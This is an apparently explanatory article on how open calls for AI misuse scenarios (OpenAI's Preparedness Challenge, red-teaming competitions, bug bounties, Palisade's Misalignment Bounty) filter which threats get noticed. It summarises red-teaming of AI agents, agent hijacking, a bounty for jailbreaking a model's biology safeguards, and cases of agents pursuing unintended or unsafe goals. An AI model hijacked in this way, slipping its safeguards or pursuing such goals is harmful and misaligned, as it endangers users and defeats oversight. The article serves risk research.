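# How open calls for misuse scenarios shape which AI threats get noticed

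## What is an open call for misuse scenarios?

An open call is a public invitation to submit ideas or findings, usually for a reward. Some companies that build AI systems, and some groups that study them, use open calls to learn how those systems could do harm. A misuse scenario describes how someone could deliberately use an AI system to cause harm. The leading example of a call for such scenarios is the Preparedness Challenge, which OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, ran in late 2023.

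Organisers of these calls see only the threats that somebody thought of, wrote up and sent in, and they act on a fraction of those. Which threats get through these stages depends a good deal on how the organiser sets up the call.

The word "threat" can mean a broad category of danger or a single story. *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (2025) calls the category a threat model and the story a risk scenario. One threat model is AI raising the abilities of people who are already cybersecurity experts. A risk scenario adds particulars such as the class of target and the time frame. A misuse scenario is a risk scenario in which a person is responsible for the harm. A hundred misuse scenarios may all belong to one threat model, so an open call can receive many entries that cover few kinds of danger.

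### Four kinds of open call

Open calls about AI differ in what people send in and in how the organiser finds out whether it is any good.

| Kind of call | What entrants submit | How the organiser checks it |
|---|---|---|
| Scenario contest | A misuse scenario on paper, with or without a demonstration | Judges read it and decide |
| Bug bounty | A flaw in a product | Staff try to reproduce it |
| Red-teaming competition | A forbidden output or action from an AI system | Organisers compare it with a list they fixed beforehand |
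| Forecasting tournament | A probability for a future event | Organisers wait for the outcome and score the forecast |

A bug bounty is a standing offer to pay outsiders for reporting flaws that the organiser can reproduce. *Incentives and Outcomes in Bug Bounties* (Wang, Banchio and colleagues, 2025) describes how Google handles these reports. Security engineers triage the reports, deciding which are worth studying, and rate each one's quality and the severity and impact of the flaw. They pass real problems to the product teams and merge reports that trace back to the same fault. Most reports do not lead to a bug. AI models can respond differently to the same input, so an attack may work on some attempts and fail on others. In the Safety Bug Bounty it opened in March, OpenAI (2026) requires an attack that hijacks a user's AI agent (a system that carries out tasks with tools such as a web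 browser) to work at least 50% of the time.

In a red-teaming competition, entrants try to make an AI system behave in ways its maker forbids. *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*, a post from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), reports that over 400 people made more than 250,000 attempts on 13 models and succeeded at least once against every model. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes another competition, in which entrants made 1.8 million attempts on 22 AI agents within 44 deployment scenarios and succeeded over 60,000 times, or about once in thirty tries. This format is good at finding new routes to harms that the organisers had already thought of, but it leaves entrants little room to add their own. It is still growing, and Gray Swan's *Latest News* for October 2026 reports that the security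 company is launching a $300,000 challenge.

The name of a call doesn't reliably show what kind it is. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) offered $25,000 to the first person to find one prompt that would get past the model's safeguards on all five of its biology questions. Since OpenAI had chosen the questions beforehand, this was a red-teaming competition, though it was called a bounty program. In July, OpenAI (2026) announced that it was turning the programme into an ongoing private one, with a "predefined" challenge and a top reward of $50,000, for vetted applicants who sign a non-disclosure agreement.

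A forecasting tournament asks people for probabilities and scores them on accuracy. A common score is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. If the event happens, a forecast of 90% scores 0.01 and a forecast of 10% scores 0.81. Forecasts can't be scored until the outcomes are known, which can take years. In the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, 169 people answered 172 questions about threats to humanity. About three years later, the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* could score only 38 of the questions.

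Some calls mix these kinds, using both reproduction and judgement. *Misalignment Bounty* (Turtayev, Fedorova et al., 2025) describes a call by the research group Palisade for cases of AI agents pursuing unintended or unsafe goals. The organisers ran each submission in an isolated test environment to check whether the behaviour was real, and used a language model to pick out the genuine cases. People then chose the prizewinners by criteria that included novelty, plausibility and "viral potential".

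### Selection effects

A selection effect is a distortion that arises because something filtered the evidence before anyone saw it. Suppose a toaster has 400 online reviews, most of them five stars, a few of them one star and hardly any in between. People who expected to dislike the toaster never bought one, and buyers who found it merely adequate had little reason to write a review. Even if all the reviews are honest, they make it look as though people either love the toaster or hate it, when the average buyer may do neither.

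If half the winning entries in a scenario contest concern fraud, readers cannot tell from the list alone whether fraud is the most serious danger or simply the one that most people can describe well.

### Five points at which a threat can drop out

The wording of a call excludes some threats before anyone writes a submission. Palisade asked for misbehaviour that arises without "deliberate abuse", which ruled out misuse altogether. That was sensible for its purpose, but it means the results are not a representative sample of AI dangers in general.

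The scenarios an open call collects also depend on who enters. A technician who maintains an obscure industrial system may know of a weakness that no AI company has considered, but the organizers won't receive the idea if the technician never hears of the contest or has an employer who forbids taking part.

Entrants choose which ideas to submit. Someone with three ideas and time to write up only one will probably pick the one that looks most likely to win. Others may hold back their most worrying idea because writing it down would create an information hazard, a risk that arises from spreading true information, such as a workable plan for harm.

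An open call also sets **what judges reward**. Turtayev and colleagues list eight criteria, among them that non-experts should grasp the threat easily and that two or three sentences should be enough to explain it. A slow or technical danger that takes a page to explain would have been unlikely to win, even if it was real. Nine of 295 submissions (about 3%) won an award.

Much depends on what the organiser does with a winning scenario. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) gives five conditions that a risk must meet before the company tracks it most closely. The risk must be plausible, measurable, severe, "net new" (out of reach with older tools) and either instantaneous or irremediable. "Severe" means death or grave injury for thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. OpenAI did not write these conditions for contest entries, but a winning scenario could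 fail to meet them. A harm that builds up slowly and that society could reverse fails the last condition, and a harm that nobody knows how to measure fails the second. Risks that don't meet all five may still become "Research Categories", which OpenAI studies without holding each new model to a threshold.

Some invented numbers show how these points combine. Suppose there are 100 possible threats, all equally dangerous. Threat A is vivid and familiar, while Threat B is dull and only a few specialists know about it.

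| Point (all figures invented) | Overall pass rate | Threats left out of 100 | Pass rate for A | Pass rate for B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wording of the call | 80% | 80 | 90% | 60% |
| Who enters | 50% | 40 | 80% | 40% |
| What they choose to submit | 50% | 20 | 80% | 40% |
| What judges reward | 20% | 4 | 50% | 10% |
| What the organiser does afterwards | 50% | 2 | 50% | 50% |
| **All five together** | **2%** | **2** | **14.4%** | **0.48%** |

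Threat A is thirty times as likely as B to be noticed, although no single point favours it by more than a factor of five, because the advantages multiply (1.5 × 2 × 2 × 5 × 1 = 30). Fixing one point would therefore still leave a large gap. If the judges treated B the same as A, B's chance would rise to 2.4%, still a sixth of A's.

The table is too tidy in at least two ways. Entrants read the judging criteria before they choose what to send, so the judges' tastes affect the pile before the judges see it. And a threat needs only one person to submit it, which makes the size of the field matter more for some ideas than for others. If each of 300 entrants independently has a 1% chance of sending in a given threat, the chance that at least one of them does is 95%. If each has a chance of 1 in 10,000, it is 3%, and doubling the field raises that only to about 6%. (These figures are invented too.)

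### Checking a flaw and checking a scenario

An engineer can check a good flaw report by following its steps and seeing whether the fault appears. This shows whether the flaw exists but not how much it matters, which is why Google's engineers rate severity and impact separately. A misuse scenario that ends in catastrophe can't be checked this way, because nobody can let it happen to see whether the author was right.

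Organisers can test parts of a scenario. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) discusses a 2024 exercise by the research organisation RAND in which teams of researchers played hostile groups planning a biological attack. A language model of that time made little appreciable difference to what the teams could do. Carpenter and colleagues ask whether the same people might later have settled on something deadlier or found other ways to use the model. The exercise could not show this because it covered only particular teams with the models of one period.

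Nuclear engineers ran into a version of this problem decades ago. Alvin Weinberg, a nuclear physicist, argued in *Science and Its Limits*, an essay from the mid-1980s, that science handles recurring events well and one-off events badly. To estimate the chance of a reactor accident, engineers try to list every sequence of failures that could cause one, then estimate how probable each sequence is. For a valve that sticks they have records. But "we can never be certain that we have identified every relevant sequence", Weinberg wrote, and only operating experience can show whether the list was adequate. The best-known study of the time, from 1975, put the median chance of a core melt at 5 in 100,000 per year of reactor operation. The melt at Three Mile Island came after about 700 reactor-years, by which point that estimate implied a chance of only 3 or 4% that one would have happened. (Weinberg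 allowed that the reactor differed from those in the study, which accounts for most of the gap.)

After Three Mile Island, the world's light-water reactors ran for some 1,500 reactor-years without another meltdown. If the true meltdown rate had been 1 in 1,000 per reactor-year, the chance of no meltdowns in that time would have been 0.999 to the power of 1,500, or 22%. Weinberg was therefore 78% confident that the rate was lower.

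AI misuse provides much less data to count. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) says that historical data is lacking, close-to-real test environments are intractable, and the steps of a scenario depend on one another in ways that are hard to model. The systems also change too fast for a long record to build up. OpenAI opened its biology bounty on GPT-5.5 in April 2026 and was moving it to GPT-5.6 by July. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which drew on a workshop with 22 experts, describes a more basic problem, which is that nobody can yet specify and bound the ways the most capable general-purpose AI fails, as nuclear and aerospace engineers can for their systems. It also finds that scenario writing has become more sophisticated, but that there are still few methods for assigning probabilities to the scenarios.

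A forecasting tournament doesn't solve this problem either. Its organizers can wait for events to settle questions that close in one to three years. But the Forecasting Research Institute found correlations close to zero between short-run accuracy and beliefs about long-run risk, so a good record on those questions is little help in deciding whom to trust about catastrophe.

Judges in a scenario contest mostly assess plausibility, or how believable a scenario seems to a reader. A plausible scenario can still have a low likelihood, which is the probability that it, or something close to it, happens in a stated period. Judges' mistakes are also harder to correct than in a bug bounty program. If Google wrongly rejects a bug report, the researcher can demonstrate the bug again, but an entrant whose scenario is wrongly rejected has nothing to demonstrate. A decade without the event wouldn't show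 that the judges were right either, because a danger with a 5% chance of happening in that decade would probably not happen.

### Why ask outsiders at all?

An organiser might conclude from this that it is better to stick to flaws. The case against doing so is that nobody can assess a danger that nobody has thought of. Carpenter and colleagues divide possible catastrophes into the unimagined, the imagined that have yet to occur, and the observed. An analyst who works only from the historical record uses only the observed ones, a habit they call the Lucretius problem. They borrow a standard insurance model in which the total loss up to time *t* is

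*X(t)* = *Z*₁ + *Z*₂ + … + *Z*<sub>*N(t)*</sub>

where *N(t)* is the number of catastrophes so far and each *Z* is the loss from one of them. To put a value on either, an analyst needs some idea of what could go wrong. Writing a scenario moves an event from the unimagined to the imagined, and an underwriter can then attach a probability and a cost to it, even if both are rough.

OpenAI gave a reason of this sort for its contest in *Frontier risk and preparedness*, which describes the aim as identifying "less obvious areas of concern" and places the exercise in the company's work on "unknown unknowns". The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI now also has providers identify a model's potential systemic risks and gauge their likelihood and severity before major decisions such as a release, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. A company that has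 to list such risks has some reason to want to include ones its own staff would not have thought of.

Carpenter and colleagues' analysis, however, favours keeping the people who imagine catastrophes independent of the people who estimate how probable they are. In 2023 OpenAI asked entrants to do both when it requested the "most unique, while still being probable" misuse.

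## What did OpenAI's 2023 Preparedness Challenge ask for and receive?

OpenAI announced the Preparedness Challenge in late October 2023, in the same post that introduced its Preparedness team. Aleksander Madry led the team, whose job was to forecast catastrophic risks from the company's models and protect against them. OpenAI linked the post to the UK's AI Safety Summit, which opened a few days later. Entries closed on 31 December.

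OpenAI also planned to use the contest for hiring, saying it would look for recruits among the top contenders. An OpenAI employee with the username leopold wrote a post about the Preparedness team on the Effective Altruism Forum. Commenters on the post listed two open jobs, national security threat researcher and research engineer, and encouraged readers to try the contest.

### The entry form

OpenAI asked entrants to imagine that they were "a malicious actor" with unrestricted access to four of its models. Whisper transcribes speech, Voice reads text aloud, GPT-4V works with text and images, and DALL·E 3 makes pictures from written descriptions. The task was to describe the "most unique, while still being probable, potentially catastrophic misuse". Entrants could take a category from the launch post or choose another. The post listed four:

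- individualized persuasion
- cybersecurity
- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats
- autonomous replication and adaptation, meaning AI systems that copy themselves and adjust to new conditions without human help

OpenAI also gave one worked example, in which an attacker causes a power cut by using the text, transcription and speech models to "socially engineer" workers at critical infrastructure sites. Social engineering means deceiving people into doing something that weakens security.

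The form gave entrants little room, with one field of up to 20 words, another of up to 100, and a link to a PDF of no more than three pages. OpenAI then asked them to imagine that they had joined the Preparedness team, and gave them two more fields, of 300 and 150 words. In one question, which a commenter copied out under leopold's post, OpenAI asked them to plan an experiment to measure the "true feasibility and potential severity" of their scenario. This question suited a job application better than a search for dangers nobody has thought of, because a person who knew of an unusual danger but had never designed a study would have struggled to answer it.

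Entrants had to imagine a malicious person, which excluded accidents. Their scenarios also had to use four existing models, although the team's remit extended to "AGI-level capabilities" (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do). This made it hard to submit scenarios that required a much more capable model. Autonomous replication was on OpenAI's list of dangers, for example, but it's difficult to see how an entrant could have built a probable case of it from a transcription model and an image generator.

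The entry form asked people to describe an attack, but some may have arrived expecting to propose a defence. The launch post described the challenge as being for "catastrophic misuse prevention", and Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Announces Preparedness Team And $25k API Credits For Top Survey Responses* likewise told readers that the prizes would go to the best suggestions for preventing misuse.

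### Entries and winners

OpenAI received "hundreds of submissions in half a dozen languages". It gave ten awards, each worth $25,000 in API credits, which pay for using OpenAI's models through other software. The graders assessed technical rigor, uniqueness, the scale of the potential damage, and clarity. OpenAI said the top ten submissions included proofs of concept and explained what the attacker gained by using AI.

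It announced ten winners but listed nine titles, in no particular grouping. By subject they fall roughly as follows.

| Subject | Published titles, some shortened |
|---|---|
| Medical care | Impeding access to medical care; interfering with a patient's medical dosage |
| Cyberattacks | Prompt injection attacks; attacks that disable computers and demand payment |
| Private or secret information | Identifying private information in public settings; reverse-engineering classified or sensitive information |
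| Extortion and fraud | Identifying targets for blackmail and scams |
| Finance | Precipitating a financial crisis in a strategically important country |
| Aviation | Causing plane crashes |

Cybersecurity is the only one of the launch post's four categories that clearly appears here. OpenAI said the exercise "helped us surface new types of risk" but didn't name them. Medical care and finance could plausibly be among them, since neither was one of the four categories.

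OpenAI later described the contest as part of its "unknown unknowns" work, which belongs to its Preparedness Framework. AGORA's *OpenAI Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, an entry in a database of AI policy documents, dates the framework's first version to 18 December 2023. The contest had less than two weeks left by then, so most entrants had probably started before they could read the framework.

### The missing criterion

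OpenAI asked for misuse that was "probable". When it announced the results, it described the entries as "unique, but still plausible". Neither "probable" nor "plausible" appears among the four grading criteria.

The more unusual a misuse is, the less likely it tends to be. Criminals mostly do what has worked before, and if nobody else has thought of a misuse, often nobody is about to try it. The wording on the form makes sense as an instruction to find the most unusual scenario above some minimum probability. But it gave no minimum and no time period, so an entrant could read "probable" as anything from "more likely than not this decade" to "not absurd".

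The role blurred it further. For a single attempt, the likelihood of harm breaks down as

*P*(harm) = *P*(someone tries) × *P*(they have the access they need) × *P*(it works)

where each factor assumes that the ones before it have happened. An entrant who plays a malicious actor with unrestricted access has already set the first two factors to 1, and only has to judge whether the plan would work. Suppose, with invented numbers, that plan X works half the time but there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that anyone tries it in a given year. Plan Y works one time in twenty, and somebody is certain to try it. If both have the access they need, X looks ten times as probable as Y to the entrant, but Y is a hundred times as likely to happen (5% against 0.05%).

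The graders may have partly accounted for probability. A plan full of technical mistakes would have scored badly on rigor, and a proof of concept is evidence that at least part of a plan works. But both concern whether an attack would succeed, not whether anyone would attempt it. The graders could also have thrown out far-fetched entries before scoring. Or OpenAI may have meant to collect ideas first and have its own staff estimate the probabilities, in which case the form didn't need the word "probable." Separating the two jobs would fit Carpenter and colleagues' later advice.

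### The missing persuasion entries

OpenAI reported that roughly 70% of entrants emphasized that its models could make malicious actors more persuasive. Their scenarios included online radicalization, polarization and political influence. None of these topics appears in the nine published titles.

Chance is a poor explanation for the absence of persuasion from the nine winning titles. If OpenAI had drawn nine winners at random from a field in which 70% of the entries were about persuasion, the probability of drawing none would have been 0.3⁹, or about 1 in 50,000. Titles usually name the harm and leave out the means, so an entry about blackmail or a financial crisis might have involved persuasion. But even if three of the nine were persuasion entries, a random draw would produce three or fewer only about 2.5% of the time.

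The uniqueness criterion alone accounts for most of this, because the more people write about the same worry, the harder it is for any one of their entries to seem unusual. If 300 people entered (OpenAI hasn't given the number), about 210 of them wrote about persuasion, and each of their entries had to stand out from roughly 209 others on the same subject.

Other criteria could have had the same effect. It is hard to show in three pages that a plan would polarise a country, or to estimate the damage. It is also hard to show that an AI system would carry out the plan much better than a team of human writers.

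Whichever criterion decided the winners, the list of them is a bad guide to what entrants thought was dangerous. From the titles alone, a reader would think entrants worried about hospitals, ransomware and aircraft. Persuasion is on the public record as their most common concern because OpenAI's graders noticed the pattern and the company mentioned it below the winners, adding that it was already studying the subject. The 70% figure may well have been the most useful finding for a risk team, though no prize rewarded it.

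### Why did so many entrants choose persuasion?

Perhaps entrants wrote about election interference because they were worried about it. A US presidential election was a year away, and political manipulation by AI was an obvious thing to fear. OpenAI had asked for the most unique misuse rather than the most worrying one, which gave entrants a reason to avoid obvious topics. But they couldn't see one another's submissions, so someone with a new twist on election interference couldn't know how many others had one too.

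*preparedness-challenge*, posted on GitHub by oscaem, describes one entry about influencing public perception, with a proof of concept. It presents the entry as a warning that political systems need better defences. The concern seems sincere, but one entry out of hundreds can't show what motivated the other entrants.

News coverage could also have given entrants the idea. Dataconomy's *OpenAI reveals Preparedness Challenge to mitigate AI risks* (2023), published as the contest opened, listed manipulation and deception first among the dangers. OpenAI's own list of four categories begins with individualized persuasion, so the launch coverage partly repeated OpenAI's message and shouldn't be counted as a wholly separate cause. Independent reporting on deepfakes and elections may have mattered more, but nobody has measured its effect on the entrants.

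The choice of models also favored persuasion. All four handle words, voices or pictures, the materials of propaganda, so an entrant who started with what the models do well would have thought of persuasion quickly. But the winners had the same four models and wrote about drug doses and financial crises, so the models can't have limited entrants to persuasion.

The worked example in the instructions used social engineering, which is persuasion by deception, and every entrant who read the instructions saw the example. Much research has examined how such examples affect people's ideas.

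### Experiments on design fixation

Design fixation is the tendency to stay close to an example one has seen when inventing something. Jansson and Smith demonstrated it in 1991 with student designers, who worked alone on problems such as a car-mounted bicycle rack, a measuring cup for blind people and a spill-proof coffee cup. Some of the students also saw a picture of an existing solution. *The Effects of Generative AI on Design Fixation and Divergent Thinking* (2024) recounts that both groups produced a similar number of designs, but the designs from students who had seen the picture resembled it more. In a further experiment, the ideas of the group with the example were less original and of fewer different kinds. Students even copied features of the example that broke the rules of the task.

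*Exposure effects in design idea generation* reports later experiments by Purcell and colleagues in which fixation appeared only when the example used principles from the designers' own area of expertise. If the same applies to the challenge, OpenAI's example would have caused more fixation among security professionals than among economists or doctors, who might not have recognised much in it to copy.

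Sio, Kotovsky and Cagan (2015), in *Fixation or inspiration*, pooled 43 design studies and found that people who saw examples produced fewer categories of ideas and more ideas related to the examples, but their ideas were more novel on average. Ideas that copied more from the examples also tended to be better. The gains were largest with few, uncommon examples. Sio and colleagues suggest that a single unusual example leads people to search one remote area deeply instead of skimming many.

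Trading breadth for depth could suit someone designing a bicycle rack, but it suits an organiser looking for unknown dangers less well. Each entrant to the Preparedness Challenge described one misuse, so the range of misuses covered depended on how much entrants differed from each other. If one example leads 300 people to search deeply in the same area, each may find something clever while other areas go unexplored. The challenge's example, an attack on infrastructure through its staff, was also not an especially unusual starting point.

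Agogué, Kazakçi and colleagues (2011), in *The Impact of Examples on Creative Design*, argue that some kinds of example restrict people's ideas while others may stimulate them. Warnings may also help. Howard et al. (2013), in *Overcoming design fixation through education and creativity methods*, gave Jansson and Smith's problems to 12 student teams and found that teaching students about fixation reduced it, though the sample was small. Even so, OpenAI could easily have added a sentence to the form asking entrants not to follow the example.

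Vasconcelos, Neroni and colleagues (2018) also questioned what the experiments measure, in *Idea representation and elaboration in design inspiration and fixation experiments*. They looked at the common finding that people who see an example produce fewer ideas. In one of the three experiments they reanalysed, 55 first-year engineering students at Cambridge had ten minutes to think of ways a growing child could avoid needing a series of larger bicycles. About half of them saw an annotated sketch of a modular bike. Vasconcelos and colleagues suspected that the sketch also showed students how much detail to provide, and that detail takes time. In two of the three, students without the example did produce more ideas and more ideas in words alone, while those with it produced more elaborate ones. Some of the drop in ideas may therefore come from students drawing more carefully rather than from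 a blocked imagination.

Another objection applies to the 70%. *Exposure effects in design idea generation* raises the possibility that people who produce ideas like the example would have produced them anyway, because experimenters often choose examples that come easily to mind. OpenAI's staff presumably chose social engineering for that reason, and it would have come easily to the entrants as well.

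### How far does this carry over to a contest?

The challenge gave its adult entrants nine weeks and a chance at $25,000, whereas the students had ten minutes. Entrants had time to get past their first idea. Unlike the students, they also had a motive to please the people awarding the prizes.

That motive appears in studies of idea contests. *Seeker Exemplars and Quantitative Ideation Outcomes in Crowdsourcing Contests* describes an experiment on examples supplied by the organiser, and notes that entrants can use them to infer what the organiser prefers. Giving examples either reduced the number of ideas or made no difference, depending on the stage of the work and whether the examples were related to the problem. This experiment is the closest match to OpenAI's contest, though it concerns how many ideas people consider more than which ones they submit.

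Contest platforms often encourage organisers to provide examples. HKUST (2021), summarising research by Tat Koon Koh at the university, warns that this can lead to "close-minded ideas". Koh (2019) examined how the number and variety of examples interact with the prize to affect how much entrants borrow from them. OpenAI gave one example, so there was no variety.

The challenge did avoid another source of imitation, because entrants couldn't see each other's submissions. According to *Innovating with Generative AI* (2026), design contests that show entrants the leading submissions get better work on average but much less original work, and contests that hide them get the reverse. Hiding the submissions should therefore have helped originality, but the entrants all read the same list and example from OpenAI and could still imitate those.

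If the worked example had been the main cause of the 70%, entries should have repeated its details, which were employees tricked at work, malware and power stations. OpenAI's summary instead mentions radicalization, polarization and political influence, which have little in common with the example beyond persuasion. They are much closer to "individualized persuasion", the first item on the launch post's list. The list is therefore a more likely cause than the example, and prior concern about elections is probably more likely than either. This ranking is a judgement that depends on OpenAI's two-sentence summary of hundreds of entries.

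### What OpenAI has not published

At the launch, OpenAI promised to publish novel ideas and entries. It appears to have released only the nine titles and the winners' names, and the winners seem to have written little in public about their entries. A detailed plan for catastrophic misuse is an information hazard, which is a respectable reason to withhold it. This could also be why the tenth title is missing, though the winner may have preferred not to appear.

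The risk of publishing the plans doesn't explain why OpenAI also withheld figures on the entries and scoring, which wouldn't reveal how to carry out an attack. "Hundreds" of entries could mean 200 or 900, so the share of winners could be anywhere from 5% to about 1%. OpenAI also hasn't said how much weight each criterion carried. Scores by topic would let an outsider check whether the persuasion entries lost on uniqueness, as seems likely, or on rigor or scale. A count of entries by topic would show whether the other 30% were spread over many dangers or concentrated on two or three, and whether attacks on infrastructure were unusually common.

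Even the full set of entries couldn't show how the example on the form affected entrants' choices, because OpenAI gave everyone the same one. Measuring its effect would have required at least two versions of the form. If OpenAI had randomly given 300 entrants a form with or without the example, a difference of more than about 10 percentage points in the share choosing persuasion would have been unlikely to be due to chance.

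## What did earlier public exercises in imagining attacks show?

OpenAI's contest had predecessors in counterterrorism and defence, some of which left a fuller public record. Many followed from the 9/11 Commission's official conclusion that "the most important failure was one of imagination". The commission wrote this in the executive summary of its 2004 report on the attacks of 11 September 2001, reproduced by OnTheIssues in *the 9/11 Commission Report*.

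The 9/11 Commission's next sentence is about leaders who did not grasp how grave the threat was. Some officials had already thought of a suicide hijacking, and *Foresight-and Hindsight*, a chapter of the Commission's full report, describes such an attack as "imaginable, and imagined". In August 1999, analysts at the Federal Aviation Administration included it in a short list of hijacking scenarios. They judged it unlikely because hijackers who died could not bargain for the release of prisoners. Military planners dropped a similar idea from an exercise, partly because they found it too unrealistic.

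People had thought of the scenario and written it down, but it was rejected when it was assessed. The aviation analysts reasoned well about a hijacker who wanted prisoners freed, but the real attackers had a different goal. Richard Clarke, who coordinated counterterrorism at the White House, testified that one more warning of this kind would have been hard to spot among tens of thousands of others. The Commission concluded that the challenge had been "to flesh out and test those scenarios" and then to act on them.

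### Science fiction writers as advisers

The US Department of Homeland Security responded by seeking ideas from science fiction writers. In May 2007 it invited a group of them, called Sigma, to a conference in Washington. Jay Cohen, the undersecretary responsible, cited the Commission and promised that "there will not be a failure of imagination in my organization", according to Physics Today's *Science fiction writers bring creativity to DHS* (2007). The writers somewhat resembled the department's usual advisers, since most had advanced degrees in science, engineering or medicine, and one was in charge of threat reduction at Los Alamos, the nuclear weapons laboratory.

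Most of the ideas that Physics Today mentions are for defensive technology, such as more reliable communications during disasters and ways to detect tunnels under the border. In *Science fiction mavens offer far out homeland security advice*, Magnuson called a Sigma panel's ideas "rambling, sometimes strident". Neither account mentions any idea that the department later used.

In 2019 the French armed forces launched a more ambitious exercise, the Red Team Défense, in which science fiction authors, scriptwriters and illustrators invented threats France might face between 2030 and 2060. *La Red Team Défense* (Roussié, Denis-Rémis and Colas, 2022) describes the programme from the organisers' side. The members had creative freedom but no military experience, so scientists and soldiers gave them the background they needed.

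Participants were free to invent scenarios, but the scenarios had to seem plausible. Roussié and colleagues explain that an implausible scenario loses its audience, because people then spend the whole discussion on whether it could happen. This practical problem would arise even with a scenario that was likely but sounded absurd.

Environmental damage appeared in all the team's work, and Roussié and colleagues treat this as a sign that armed forces need to think about it. They may well be right, but the repetition is weak evidence because the scenarios came from one team working with one university, which could easily have brought the same concern to all of them.

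Sangar (2025) makes a more serious criticism in *Deciphering the militarizing effect of military practices of threat forecasting*, arguing that the public scenarios show civilian institutions failing and only the army able to cope. In one scenario, people retreat into isolated virtual communities until soldiers dismantle them and reunite the country. If Sangar is right, the ministry's interests affected which threats the writers found, even though it had hired them to challenge its habits.

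The programme held its third and final season in June 2023, by which time more than 50 experts had taken part, according to Université PSL's *A Final Season for Red Team Defense*. Part of the work is secret, so outsiders can't tell whether it changed any military plan, and Roussié and colleagues give no example of a plan that it changed. Both the French and the American organisers picked their writers, so these exercises are a poor guide to who answers an open call.

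### The Movie-Plot Threat Contest

In April 2006, the American security expert Bruce Schneier ran a contest on his blog inviting anyone to submit ideas for "the most unlikely, yet still plausible" terrorist attacks. OpenAI used a similar phrase 17 years later. Under the rules, which Schneier restates in *Movie Plot Threat Contest*, the attack had to cause terror, do lasting damage to the US economy, or change the country's politics or culture. He encouraged grandiose goals.

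Schneier also described the attacker, a group of 20 to 30 unskilled people with about $500,000 to spend on skills and equipment. OpenAI's entrants had unrestricted access to four models and no stated budget or number of helpers. Specifying the attacker makes plots easier to compare because it rules out plans that need, for example, a thousand trained soldiers. But Schneier's entrants could still assume that somebody wanted to carry out the attack.

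The contest had drawn 580 comments after about three weeks, and 892 by the time Schneier picked a winner in June. He printed and bound them as a 195-page book titled "The Big Book of Terrorist Plots". He seems to have attracted the entries without offering a specific prize, because in *Movie-Plot Threat Contest Winner* he tells the winner that he is still working out what the prize is. There were fewer than 892 separate plots, since he had also asked readers to comment on one another's entries. Entrants could read what others had posted, so some ideas may have been popular partly because people copied them.

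He sorted the plots into a few broad categories:

- attacks on infrastructure such as power, water, food and telephones
- "big-ticket" plots, with very public targets or high-tech components
- low-tech attacks that go on and on
- actual movie plots, many of them comical or based on science fiction, which he set aside

The hundreds of comments therefore yielded three kinds of attack that he took seriously. When he first screened them, he also discarded the sort of material that Homeland Security sought a year later.

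Schneier expected the winner to be the plot that best exploited people's tendencies to exaggerate risks, such as those that are spectacular and rare, beyond their control, or widely discussed. A contest judged this way rewards threats for seeming worse than they are. Schneier intended this as satire on public fears, and the winning entry, an infrastructure attack, was a good example of the genre. He almost didn't want to choose a winner, since "the real point is the enormous list of them all".

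Even that list was incomplete, because several people emailed Schneier to say their ideas were too terrifying to post, and some wouldn't tell him what they were. Others accused him of helping terrorists. He replied that both groups wrongly assumed that attacks are easy and that terrorists lack only ideas. He wrote that good ideas were "a dime a dozen" and that "the hard part is execution". Some of the plots needed very little skill or equipment, yet there had been no terrorist attack in the United States since 2001. His main explanation was that willing recruits are hard to find and plans are hard to coordinate and carry out.

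The contest is better evidence that attacks are easy to imagine than that they are hard to carry out. It showed that a blog can collect frightening plots quickly and for free, though nobody tested whether any of them would work. The scarcity of real attacks fits Schneier's view that execution is hard, but attacks would also be scarce if execution were fairly easy and hardly anyone wanted to try. Schneier counted the shortage of recruits as part of the difficulty, which mixes the two explanations.

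By 2009 Schneier was running the movie-plot threat contest for the fourth time and had become harder to please. In *Fourth Movie-Plot Threat Contest Winner* (Schneier, 2009), he writes that there were scary entries and plausible entries, "but hardly any were both at the same time". Many people had ignored the rules. Because the rules asked for a conspiracy theory blaming terrorists for a real event, his verdict is only loosely relevant to contests that ask for future attacks.

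It also doesn't prove that frightening ideas tend to be implausible. To use invented figures, if one in five entries were scary, one in five were plausible, and the two qualities were unrelated, only one in 25 would be both. An organiser who asks for two uncommon qualities at once should expect to reject nearly all entries.

Commenters complained that the winning entry resembled various films. The winner replied that two of the day's top news stories had prompted it and that part of the idea came from a film. This is one person's account, but it is direct testimony that the news can supply an entrant's topic, whereas in OpenAI's case that is only a guess.

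### DARPA's Improv programme

DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, added the testing that Schneier's contest lacked. In March 2016 it invited engineers, biologists, information technologists and skilled hobbyists to show how products on general sale could become threats to the US military. John Main, who ran the programme, said in DARPA's *Mining Everyday Technologies to Anticipate Possibilities* (2016) that the agency had previously put such questions to a small group of experts. He said that with so much powerful technology on the market, any such group "only covers a small slice" of what is possible.

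DARPA officials refused to say what kinds of project they hoped for because they didn't want to influence the submissions, according to Popular Science's *New DARPA Program Wants You To Turn Hoverboards And BB-8s Into Weapons*. However, Defense One's *DARPA wants a leg-up on off-the-shelf weapons* reports that the agency was particularly interested in non-military fields such as construction and transport. OpenAI gave its entrants more guidance, including four categories and a worked example.

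Applicants first submitted a two-page abstract. DARPA then invited full proposals for the ideas it liked and paid for the selected ones in stages. Popular Science lists those stages.

| Stage | Time | Award |
|---|---|---|
| Feasibility study | 30 days | up to $40,000 |
| Working prototype | 75 days | $70,000 |
| Evaluation of the prototype | a short period | $20,000 |

Stages save money because weak ideas drop out early. Taking 20 ideas through all three would cost up to $2.6 million. If only eight survived the feasibility study and four of those produced a prototype worth evaluating, the bill would be $1.44 million. (The numbers of ideas are invented, and the prices are DARPA's.)

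The larger gain is that the organiser learns more from a prototype than from a two-page description, which lets a reader judge only whether an idea sounds workable. A prototype shows whether a particular team could build the thing, how long it took and what it cost. This is evidence about execution, which Schneier thought was the hard part, but not evidence that anyone would attempt the attack. Failure is also harder to interpret than success, because another team might have managed it, and DARPA's teams had to obey the law while an enemy would not.

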